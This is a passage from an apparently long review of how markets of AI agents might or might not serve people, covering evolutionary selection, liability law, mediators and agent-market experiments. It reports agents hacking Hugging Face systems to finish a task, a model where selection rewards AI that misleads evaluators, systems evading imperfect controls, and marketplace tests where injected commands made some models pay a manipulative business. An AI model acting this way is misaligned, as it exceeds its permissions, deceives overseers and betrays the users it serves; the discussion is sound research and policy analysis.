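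A company that served its owners could automate as thoroughly as its rivals, join the same web and produce just as efficiently, so it isn't obvious why it would lose this contest. One possible reason is that serving people costs money. Suppose two firms start at the same size and earn 10% a year on their capital. If one pays its shareholders 3% of its capital each year and the other reinvests everything, the second will be about four times as large as the first after 50 years.

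But the second firm's shareholders own those assets too. Patient owners could reinvest for 50 years and then spend four times as much. Reinvestment by itself takes nothing away from people. It becomes dangerous if the owners can no longer collect what the company owes them, or if the company damages something that has no price. Both happen in Critch's stories, where companies become too well defended for people to shut down, and they use up air, water and farmland. The resource use is an ordinary externality, like the baker's smoke but much larger. A production web doesn't meet the conditions of the first welfare theorem, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

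Kulveit and colleagues made the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. AI could take over these roles one at a time, and institutions that relied less on people would gain an advantage. Each change might look sensible to whoever made it, but people would lose influence in one area after another, and with it the means to regain influence elsewhere.

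This extends Hart's point about voluntary cooperation from law to the whole of society. It requires neither a disobedient AI nor a sudden takeover, which makes it harder to rule out than the other versions, but also harder to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, observes that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is fair to question, because advanced chips depend on long supply chains, stable power grids and enforceable contracts, so an AI industry that weakened the institutions around it could also slow itself down. But an institution can stop serving people and still keep these systems running.

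### Selection by breeders and in the wild

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection needs variation among individuals, differences in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring that resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt the agents that do best against rivals, and he expects these to be agents that deceive others and gain power.

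*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, even if the systems have no selfish motives. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers would qualify, and so would an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. This broad definition makes the prediction more likely to come true, but it also covers some ordinary commercial decisions.

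Boudry and Friederich reply that we can infer very little from the three conditions about what will evolve. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have chosen many of them for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people seldom gets to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Selection in the wild tends to produce creatures that look after themselves, while a breeder gets whatever traits he or she selects for. Developers have had that control over AI, because they decide which systems to release and which to drop.

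They don't claim that controlled breeding is safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might breed software to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves outside human control would be very dangerous.

Market competition doesn't have to reward recklessness either. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say nuclear power followed a similar course. But regulators and courts were responsible for much of the improvement in both industries, and a plane crash is hard to hide. If a machine built 1.01 copies of itself instead of one, no such accident would alert its customers.

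Boudry and Friederich also answer the worry about opacity. Farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked, though the results were sometimes harmful, such as a poisonous potato. This is a good reply to the claim that opacity alone makes selection blind, but it doesn't fully answer Ely and Szentes. A farmer chooses which animals become parents, whereas owners in the model choose only how many resources to give a machine, and the machine decides how many offspring to have. By Boudry and Friederich's own standard, these machines are no longer domesticated, although anyone can still unplug them.

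In a 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry raised further objections, which Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers. They point out that anyone can copy and alter a published AI model, so there is no single breeder. Developers may select for docility while online platforms select for whatever holds users' attention. Boudry replies that dogs never had a single breeder either, and that many breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one dangerous type. Software designed to be addictive may do harm, but he blames that on its designers' motives, not on blind evolution.

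That distinction matters less for understanding what markets do than Boudry suggests. Ely and Szentes's machines have no motives, and people still end up with nothing. Users may not care much whether a harmful program spread because someone profited from it or because it was good at spreading.

Müller and his colleagues also argue that developers select AI for intelligence, which affects how easy it is to control, whereas breeders normally select animals for traits that don't, such as coat colour or milk. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make chess moves, so even a very strong one could hardly escape. Agents that can buy computing power and write software have many more options, so chess programs are weak evidence about them.

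Both sides agree that containing self-copying AI would be difficult, because imperfect controls favour the systems that get round them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They disagree about how close this danger is. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, by which uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable signs that a deployed system has become able to evolve, because a farming metaphor doesn't give regulators anything specific to act on.

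### When the breeder makes mistakes

Control over reproduction helps people only if they can recognise what they want. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. This is breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but the successors may have little in common with the systems that designed them.

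Harris finds that the systems people reward most need not take over. A system that does well today may design poor successors, so the ability to produce good descendants over many generations matters more than immediate success. But if the reward a system can earn is limited, and every system has at least a minimum chance of passing on a locked copy of itself, the population ends up concentrated on the systems with the highest reward it can reach.

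That is good news only if the reward measures the right thing. Suppose evaluators score systems by how capable they seem. One system earns 9 points for real ability, and another earns 8 for ability and 3 by misleading the evaluators. The second gets more computing power and more descendants, although it is worse at the job. Harris shows that if deception adds to reward in this way, selection favours deception along with ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. (His model leaves out communication between AI systems, and any adjustment they make to how people behave.)

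An experiment suggests that objectivity isn't enough. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program replaced it with a new one that had a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

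In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. In a third group, agents had no money, and the program removed two of them at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
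|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nobody told the agents about the payment rules, and they had no memory, so they couldn't have planned any of this. The changes in the third group weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording alone may have made the instructions more thorough. When the two markets are compared with that group, selection explains three of their four changes. The exception is the rise in token use in the market where wrong answers cost money.

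The market that charged for tokens paid the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, so mistakes themselves brought no advantage. Accuracy fell because agents that write less also do less working out, and the two traits were closely correlated in all three groups. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end of that market descended from a single founder. Token counts are also a highly objective measure, and no agent deceived an evaluator, yet the population became very good at using few tokens and almost useless at arithmetic.

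These agents didn't copy themselves or seek power, so the experiment is no evidence for Hendrycks's more pessimistic predictions. It supports the simpler claim that selection can destroy something people value when nobody pays for it. The customers in the token market paid 100 for any answer. Few real customers would do that for long if they could tell that nine out of ten answers were wrong. When wrong answers cost money, the same process of bankruptcy and copying raised accuracy to 94%.

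## The view that markets for AI agents need new institutions

In the simulated arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents running on one language model became accurate when mistakes cost them money and almost useless when writing cost them money. Some economists and computer scientists expect that whether competition among AI agents serves people will likewise depend on the rules. Human markets already depend on law, so on this view the useful question is which laws and market rules AI agents would need.

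### Laws made for people

Hadfield and Koh argue that voluntary trade depends on a body of law that most people take for granted. Property law determines who owns the goods, contract law makes promises enforceable, and agency law determines when one person can make commitments on another's behalf. Even firms exist only because of corporate law. Lawmakers wrote these laws for humans and the organisations they run.

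Legal identity is the easiest of these institutions to overlook. In a village, everyone knows who broke a promise, but a city of strangers needs a system for identifying people. Hadfield and Koh trace such systems back to Qin dynasty China, which imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and to ancient Athens, where only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court. Today a company has to register before it can sue or be sued, and a credit agency can't rate a borrower it can't identify. AI agents have no equivalent, so a seller who takes an order from one might never find out whom to bill.

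### Who answers for an agent

One remedy is to register every trading agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) develops a version in which a registrar would know who is accountable for each agent. The system could confirm that an agent has an accountable party without revealing who it is, and a trading partner would learn that party's identity from what the agent presents. Before each action, software would also check whether the agent has the legal authority to take it.

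The law seldom holds people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent. Even strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, has exceptions for unforeseeable events. Agency law also limits liability, since an employer answers only for what an employee does within the authority the employer gave or seemed to give. It's hard to say what an owner has authorised by telling an agent to "go make $1 million", and Hadfield and Koh doubt that owners will be able to reliably control what the agent does next. Developers have trouble controlling agents too. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they treated hacking as a way to solve a hard task.

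A legislature could make an agent's registered owner pay for all the harm the agent causes, whether or not it was foreseeable. Owners would be more careful, but small firms might give up useful agents because one accident could ruin them. Developers would also have less reason to make their models safe if customers paid for every accident. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that present liability law has essential gaps, especially for developers.

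Hadfield and Koh's second option is to make an agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. The agent could sue and be sued in its own name, and it would have assets that a court could seize.

One problem with making agents liable is that nobody can seize more than they own. Suppose an agent owns 100 and considers a deal with a 95% chance of earning 20 and a 5% chance of causing 1,000 in damage. On average the deal earns 19 and causes 50 in damage, so it does more harm than good. But the agent can't pay more than 100, so it expects to pay only 5 in damages, and the deal looks profitable to it. Anyone who wanted to escape responsibility could set up agents with almost no money. Companies with limited liability create the same problem, and compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce it in both cases.

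*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls a link from an agent to a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity would pick out the agent itself, as something with stable goals that the law can hold to account. The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, and compares it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but couldn't touch the employee. The comparison works only if penalties change what an agent does. A fine may deter an agent that cares about money, but others may be indifferent to it. Courts would also have to decide whether a thousand copies of one model with different instructions are one agent or a thousand. (A separate argument for letting AI systems own things, which Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes, is that they would then have something to lose by rebelling.)

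### Records and licences

A public record of agents' conduct could replace some of the fear of disgrace that restrained Smith's merchants. It's less clear how long such a record should last. A permanent blacklist would exclude a good agent over one accidental breach of contract. If records never expire, customers may also favour the few agents with long, good histories, so that newcomers never get a chance. Agents might also manipulate their records. In a model by Pei (2025), cited by Hadfield and Koh, traders can do this, and cooperation always breaks down if they are long-lived but sometimes survives if they last for a moderate time. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. That would give agents a reason to protect a good record, but the buyer could have a good reputation without having earned it.

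Their last option is a digital form of occupational licensing. An agent would need particular training and tests before it could practise law, trade securities or run a power grid. Some agents might have to stay on approved platforms, where somebody could monitor them.

Licensing requires inspectors who know what to look for. An inspector can crash-test a car without visiting the factory, but the largest AI models are harder to judge from outside. Small models don't behave like large ones, public laboratories can't afford to rebuild the large models, and companies keep their data and training methods secret. Governments could demand access, as tax authorities do with accounts, but tax authorities know what they are checking for, and governments don't yet know whether or how to regulate AI. Companies might also manipulate what they disclose, much as banks game regulators' stress tests.

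### An economy with a border

In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how closely agent markets should connect to the human economy. They call the linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", and classify such economies by whether someone designed them and how easily effects pass between them and the human economy.

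| | Open to the human economy | Largely separate from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed it | Agents simply join existing markets | People and agents trade little because dealing with each other is awkward |
| Somebody designed it | Agent markets have their own rules and controlled links to ordinary ones | Researchers test agents in a closed economy |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an economy of AI agents that nobody designed and that is closely connected to the human economy. They worry about a repeat of the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off share prices within 15 minutes. A border between the two economies might stop a crash among agents from reaching people's savings. One way to build it would be to give agents their own currency and limit its exchange for ordinary money. The border couldn't be complete, because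 a sealed economy would be no use to anybody outside it. No single company or government can decide how open the whole system is, and a firm that kept its agents behind the border could lose business to firms that didn't.

Because agents act too fast for people to supervise each trade, the paper proposes three levels of oversight. AI monitors would watch the market, automated adjudicators would freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. This would probably catch ordinary fraud, though monitors built on the same models as the traders might share their blind spots.

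The paper proposes dividing resources through an auction based on one from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of agent currency, and users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose there are 10 hours of computing time and 10 places at the front of a queue, and Ada and Ben each get 100 credits to spend on them. Ada values an hour at 3 and a place at 1, while Ben values an hour at 1 and a place at 3. If each hour and each place costs 10 credits, Ada's agent buys all the hours and Ben's buys all the places. Each person gets a bundle they value at 30 and would value the other's at only 10. In general, when budgets are equal and prices clear the market, nobody prefers another person's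 bundle, because they could have bought it instead.

The auction therefore deals with the unequal endowments that left Ada with half a unit of each good and Ben with nine and a half, which the first welfare theorem does not address. But it equalises only budgets, not the skill to use them. If Ada has a poor agent, she may envy purchases she could have afforded, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

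One person could also cheat by posing as a thousand people and collecting a thousand budgets. The paper suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for each other. The equality would also disappear if rich users could freely buy extra credits with ordinary money. Somebody would also have to persuade or compel computer owners to put their machines into the shared pool.

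### Changing the game before the agents meet

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, focus on an earlier stage, when owners choose which agents to deploy. They propose mediators, which are platforms or other bodies that can change the rules for that choice so that selfish decisions lead to better results.

In the main example, two firms use agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm can choose a costly model or a cheap one, and Firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The table shows the payoffs, with Firm 1's first.

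| | Firm 1: costly | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2: costly | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2: costly, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2: cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model whatever Firm 2 does, and Firm 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore end up in the bottom right corner, with 3.90 each. Both would be better off in the top left corner, with costly models and no tool, but neither has a reason to switch to the costly model.

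If the platform bans the tool, both firms choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. Their total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table.

The ban helps because the tool costs more than it adds to the firms' joint gain. When both firms use cheap models, it raises their joint bargaining gain from 10 to about 10.24 but costs Firm 2 about 0.91. Firm 2 buys it anyway because it also raises Firm 2's share of the gain from 45% to 53%. Most of the tool's value to Firm 2 is money that would otherwise have gone to Firm 1.

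The ban lowers Firm 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85 and raises Firm 1's by 0.72. Firm 1 could pay Firm 2 0.1 and leave both better off than without the ban, but the ban doesn't require this payment. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers to illustrate a market failure, so the example proves that a ban can help but doesn't show how often it would. If the tool added more than 0.91 to the joint gain, banning it would lower the total. The platform would have to find out what the tool is worth, and Firm 2 would have an incentive to exaggerate.

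Mediators can also use gentler methods. In another of the paper's games, two firms' agents must use the same message format, but each firm prefers a different one. If they match, the firm that gets its favourite earns 5 and the other earns 3. If they don't match, both lose 2. The mediator promises Firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses its favourite while Firm 2 uses the other format. Firm 1 then does best with its favourite whatever Firm 2 does, so Firm 2 matches it and the mediator never has to pay. For a fairer result, the mediator can instead toss a coin to decide which format to recommend. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each earns 4 on average.

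### Costs that fall on outsiders

Everyone affected in these games is a player, but an AI agent's decisions can also affect people who have no say in them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it considers everyone it affects. They imagine a developer whose recommendation system keeps users engaged but polarises their politics. Direct alignment has failed if the developer never wanted this. But if he finds out and carries on, the system is serving his goals and the failure is one of social alignment, so making the system more obedient would only help him pursue those goals.

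Korinek and Balwit suggest treating harms of this kind with the remedies economists usually apply to externalities. They prefer a tax to a ban when some of the activity is worth having, and the revenue can go to the people the activity harms. They would impose some rules directly on AI systems as well as on operators. Such rules are sometimes easier to enforce. For example, a regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than it could check the judgement of hundreds of loan officers.

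Social alignment needs some idea of what society wants, though, and that is hard to get. Kenneth Arrow, who helped to prove the welfare theorem, also showed that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few mild conditions and always produce a consistent overall ranking unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask AI systems to respect only the choices on which most people agree. This still allows competition, because most societies accept the harm a firm does to its rivals by winning customers.

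In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, applies the idea of an externality to the most extreme case. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can bargain with the baker. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain, but the city can regulate it. Regulating global pollution requires governments to agree with one another. Politicians have little reason to act if the damage comes decades later, and even less if experts dispute whether there is any.

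Miller thinks the risk that a superhuman AI will kill everyone has all of these features. Competitors overtake a company that slows down to reduce the risk, and companies replace employees who resign, so the race could continue even if everyone in it wanted it to stop. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the risk is negligible. It also fits employees better than chief executives because, as one reader pointed out, a chief executive who fears extinction has far more influence over the company's direction than an employee does.

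His tentative remedy is to let AI companies collude, since a cartel has less reason to innovate quickly. He admits that its members could become dangerously powerful. Another reader objected that each company would also be tempted to cheat and race ahead.

The Coase theorem says that private bargaining can deal with an externality if property rights are clear and transaction costs are low. Suppose a bakery's noise does $80 of harm to the neighbours and a quieter oven costs $50. The baker buys the oven whether the neighbours have a right to quiet or he has a right to make noise, but in the second case the neighbours pay him between $50 and $80 to do it.

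This reader argues that the main obstacle with AI is weak property rights, because a powerful system could overthrow the governments that enforce them. The remedies would be legal limits on AI, governments that are harder to overthrow, and more gradual progress. Miller agreed that property rights aren't strong enough to handle the risks of AI.

But governments would have to do most of these things before any bargaining could start, so the reply is close to the case for regulation. Secure rights wouldn't be enough either. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so, like the agent with assets of 100, it would ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Companies would have to pay for the risk in advance, through insurance or a fee, and somebody would have to estimate how large the risk is.

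### Rules in force and on trial in 2026

Most of these institutions were still proposals in 2026, but California had one in force. AB 316, in effect since 1 January of that year, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, as Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* explains. A claimant still has to show that the defendant is responsible for the harm.

In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, it would expose the builders of agents and the businesses that use them to civil and criminal liability when agents hack something. Meanwhile, one large provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

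Vahtras (2026), in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, argued for closing the accountability gap before businesses came to rely on agents. Estonia's government later drafted a plan to register agents. *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) describes how a code would link an agent to a person so that authorities could check whom it is acting for. The first version covered companies and allowed several agents each. The government has since reduced the plan to one agent per individual, and experts still warn that it could create security risks and miss its goals. Sellers could not use the reduced register to check an agent that belongs to a company.

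China planned a national standard for connecting agents, with a single identity system for all of them, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that has settled commercial disputes for a century, introduced an open standard called the Legal Context Protocol. It lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, governing law and dispute procedure.

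In a trial at a gathering called Edge Esmeralda, five hundred people each had an AI agent that proposed meetings and struck small bargains for them. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* likens the trial to Adam Smith's Scotland, where trade grew so fast that the courts filled with cases the law had no categories for. The trial was an easy test, however, because people who have chosen to spend time together have little reason to cheat.

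### The case against new rules

Hayek would have asked how the rule-makers could know enough. A platform that bans a bargaining tool needs to know what the tool adds, and an inspector needs to know which behaviour is dangerous, but the firms that use these systems usually know more. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that markets often correct themselves and that intervention can do more harm than good, and they call for research on how to tell when mediation is needed. The objection is stronger against detailed design rules than against rules about identity and liability, which leave decisions to people with local knowledge and hold them responsible for the results.

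Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Wernick (2026), in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, opposes licensing a few AI firms and cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries tend to capture their regulators and use them to keep out rivals. Even an honest licensing system favours large firms. A million-dollar test adds one dollar per customer for a firm with a million customers and a hundred dollars per customer for a firm with ten thousand. Wernick would rather ask what rights everybody else has against whoever controls the technology.

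Some rules instead open markets up. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit agents that their users choose. The largest companies would gain little from such a law. Under it, an Amazon customer could send her own agent to shop there, and if she used Amazon's assistant instead, it would have to act in her interest, not the company's.

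Strict rules may also drive agents to places without them. Tomašev and colleagues mention one possible answer, making it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. That could work where buyers are easy to reach, because an agent based abroad would still have to register to sell to them. It would do little about Miller's externality, since a catastrophe could start in a country without such rules. One of Miller's readers said that governments never managed to keep nuclear arsenals small but did keep plutonium off the open market, and suggested treating the most advanced AI chips like plutonium. Another doubted that this would work for current chips, because they have too many ordinary uses for any government to control them so tightly.

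## Whose wants would the market serve

A market responds to the wants that traders express with money. People who shop for themselves mostly express their own wants, while a delegated agent expresses what it takes its user's wants to be. An autonomous agent may bring wants that no human has. Liability rules determine who pays for the damage an agent does, but an agent could obey every rule and still buy things that people don't want.

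### Wrong bundles and wrong prices

Hadfield and Koh compare instructing a shopping agent to writing a contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. Instructions likewise can't cover every choice among thousands of products, so the agent has to guess, which leads to two distortions.

An agent that misjudges what a person wants may get her the wrong bundle, just as if she had made the mistake herself. In the earlier market, where Ada owned 10 units of x and Ben owned 10 of y, Ada's best bundle was 5 units of each, worth 25 to her. If her agent overestimates her taste for x and ends up with 7 of x and 3 of y, the bundle is worth only 21 to her.

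Perrier shows that this loss is at most twice the agent's largest error in valuing a bundle. Suppose the agent is never off by more than 2. It might rate both the best bundle, worth 25 to Ada, and the lopsided one, worth 21, at 23, and then pick either. But it would never pick a bundle worth less than 21 to her. If the agent's valuations are fairly close to Ada's, she therefore loses little, as long as her budget stays the same.

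The other distortion can change her budget, because prices may stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this won't happen if the market is large enough that no single buyer affects prices, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero.

Suppose there are many Adas and equally many Bens, who all really want to spend half their budget on each good. The table shows what happens when their agents get this wrong.

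| Agents' mistakes | Price of x in terms of y | Each Ada ends with (x, y) | Each Ben ends with (x, y) | Value to Ada, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 25, 25 |
| Independent: half spend 60% on x, half spend 40% | 1 | (6, 4) or (4, 6) | (6, 4) or (4, 6) | 24, 24 |
| Shared: all spend 60% on x | 1.5 | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 36, 16 |

Independent mistakes leave everyone slightly worse off but don't change the price. When all the agents overspend on x, its price rises because the supply is fixed. The Adas, who own the x, get richer at the Bens' expense, although nobody cheated. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, since no Ada and Ben could both gain by trading again, so a test of efficiency would not detect the problem.

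If producers could turn y into x one for one, the price would stay at 1 and the harm would come from the mix of goods produced. The economy would make 12 units of x and 8 of y for every pair of traders, and everyone would end with a bundle worth 24. Producers would be responding correctly to demand that does not match what people want.

### Why copies of one model don't cancel out

Suppose each agent's spending share is typically wrong by 10 percentage points (the standard deviation of its error). If n agents make independent errors, their average is typically wrong by 10/√n points.

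Now suppose that all the agents are copies of one model. Part of each error, typically 6 points, comes from the model and is the same for every copy. The rest, typically 8 points, varies with the owner's instructions. Each agent is as accurate as before, since 6² + 8² = 10², but the average of n agents is now typically wrong by √(36 + 64/n) points.

| Number of agents | Typical error of the average, independent agents | Typical error of the average, copies of one model |
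|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 6.00 |

Ten thousand copies are hardly better than a hundred, because adding agents averages away only what differs between owners. Hadfield and Koh expect the same problem when firms copy one agent within and between companies.

People also share mistakes, for example when they follow a fashion. The relevant comparison is between the errors shoppers share now and those their agents would share, and nobody has measured it across a whole economy. One advantage of agents sharing an error is that a developer who notices it can correct every copy at once.

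### Mistakes that lower prices

Agents' mistakes can even help buyers as a group. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies what happens when someone can raise particular buyers' willingness to pay before a monopolist sets its price. The paper is about targeted advertising, but Hadfield and Koh apply its result to agents whose choices differ from their owners' preferences.

Suppose 100 people value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the product costs nothing to make. The seller earns the most by charging 0.50, which sells 50 units and brings in 25. In Dai and Koh's example, the distortion that is best for buyers lowers the price to about 0.27. To earn 25 at that price, the seller has to sell to about 93 people, but only 73 value the product at more than 0.27. The agents of the other 20 therefore have to pay more than the product is worth to their owners.

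Those 20 people lose about 2 in total, while the other 73 gain about 26.6. Before counting the cost of the distortion, buyers together end up with nearly twice the 12.5 they would have had with perfectly faithful agents.

Someone has to choose which buyers to mislead and by how much, because random mistakes wouldn't have this effect. When the aim is to help the seller, the price rises to about 0.82 instead, so the result depends on who designs the agents. Any of the unlucky 20 might also reasonably object to an agent that overpays so that other buyers can pay less.

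### Matching people through their clones

Some wants are harder to convey than a simple preference. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) considers programs that imitate individual people and search for a partner, an employee or a therapist on their behalf. In her model, a personality is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and every candidate lies within a distance of 1 from the searcher. The closer two people are, the better the match. Meeting in person reveals the true distance. A clone's position is its owner's plus a random error in every dimension, and the platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to the searcher's.

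With a single trait, the closest of m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away. If the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, even a platform with unlimited candidates can't get the average distance below about 0.113, because two clones can match exactly when their owners differ. Meeting just eight people in person does slightly better, with an average of 1/9, or about 0.111.

Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats the platform, and that two suffice once there are enough traits. With many traits, nearly all candidates are almost equally far away, so the clone that looks best is mostly the one whose errors happen to make it look closer.

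The theorem's striking result depends partly on favorable assumptions. With errors of 0.1, two meetings are enough only once there are roughly 150 traits. The greatest possible distance stays at 1 however many traits there are, while each new trait adds its own error. The model also assumes that people judge compatibility perfectly when they meet, which few people would claim to do.

Another of Liang's results applies more directly. If the platform has more data on one of two otherwise identical groups, it matches the searcher to someone from that group more than half the time. People who guard their privacy would therefore be matched less often, even if they were just as suitable.

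*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, suggests that AI agents will catch on more readily where people's wants are easy to explain. A person selling a home cares mainly about price and speed. A buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the light in the kitchen, and an agent's small errors about each can add up.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Experiments give some idea of how far agents' choices depart from what their owners want. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, released in 2025, is a simulated market in which AI agents for 100 customers dealt with AI agents for 300 businesses, including restaurants and home-improvement firms. The researchers invented all the data, so they knew exactly what each customer wanted. Customers needed every item and amenity on their list, and the researchers measured their welfare as the value of what they got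 minus the price.

Several leading models of 2025 came close to the best possible total when they started with the three best matches, but they did worse when the list of search results was longer.

| Model | Customer welfare with 3 results | Customer welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
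| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini contacted more than a hundred and still did worse than it did with three. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

Five models also accepted the first offer they received 80% to 100% of the time. In the accompanying paper, *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) report that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as good quality.

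Hadfield and Koh's condition rules out this kind of error. The error always favours the fastest business, so it doesn't average to zero, and a mixture of models from different companies wouldn't cancel it. A restaurant would gain more orders by speeding up its replies than by improving its food.

Outsiders could exploit some of the agents too. In tests, businesses made false claims, such as invented awards and warnings about food poisoning at rivals, or sent commands meant to override the customer's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it sent such commands.

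All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. An instruction to wait for three offers might make the agents less hasty. The simulated businesses also couldn't learn from experience, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the results would get once real businesses discovered the agents' weaknesses.

### Claude trades for Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got $100 to spend. AI agents representing the employees then haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting them, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

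Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The only version that led to actual exchanges was one of the all-Opus ones, so the losses of people with the weaker model were hypothetical.

Those losses were fairly large for such a small market. Participants with Haiku completed about two fewer deals each than those with Opus, and the average participant in the real market took part in only about five. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

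The missing deals matter more for efficiency than the prices do. A worse price moves money from one colleague to another, but when a deal never happens, both sides lose what they would have gained.

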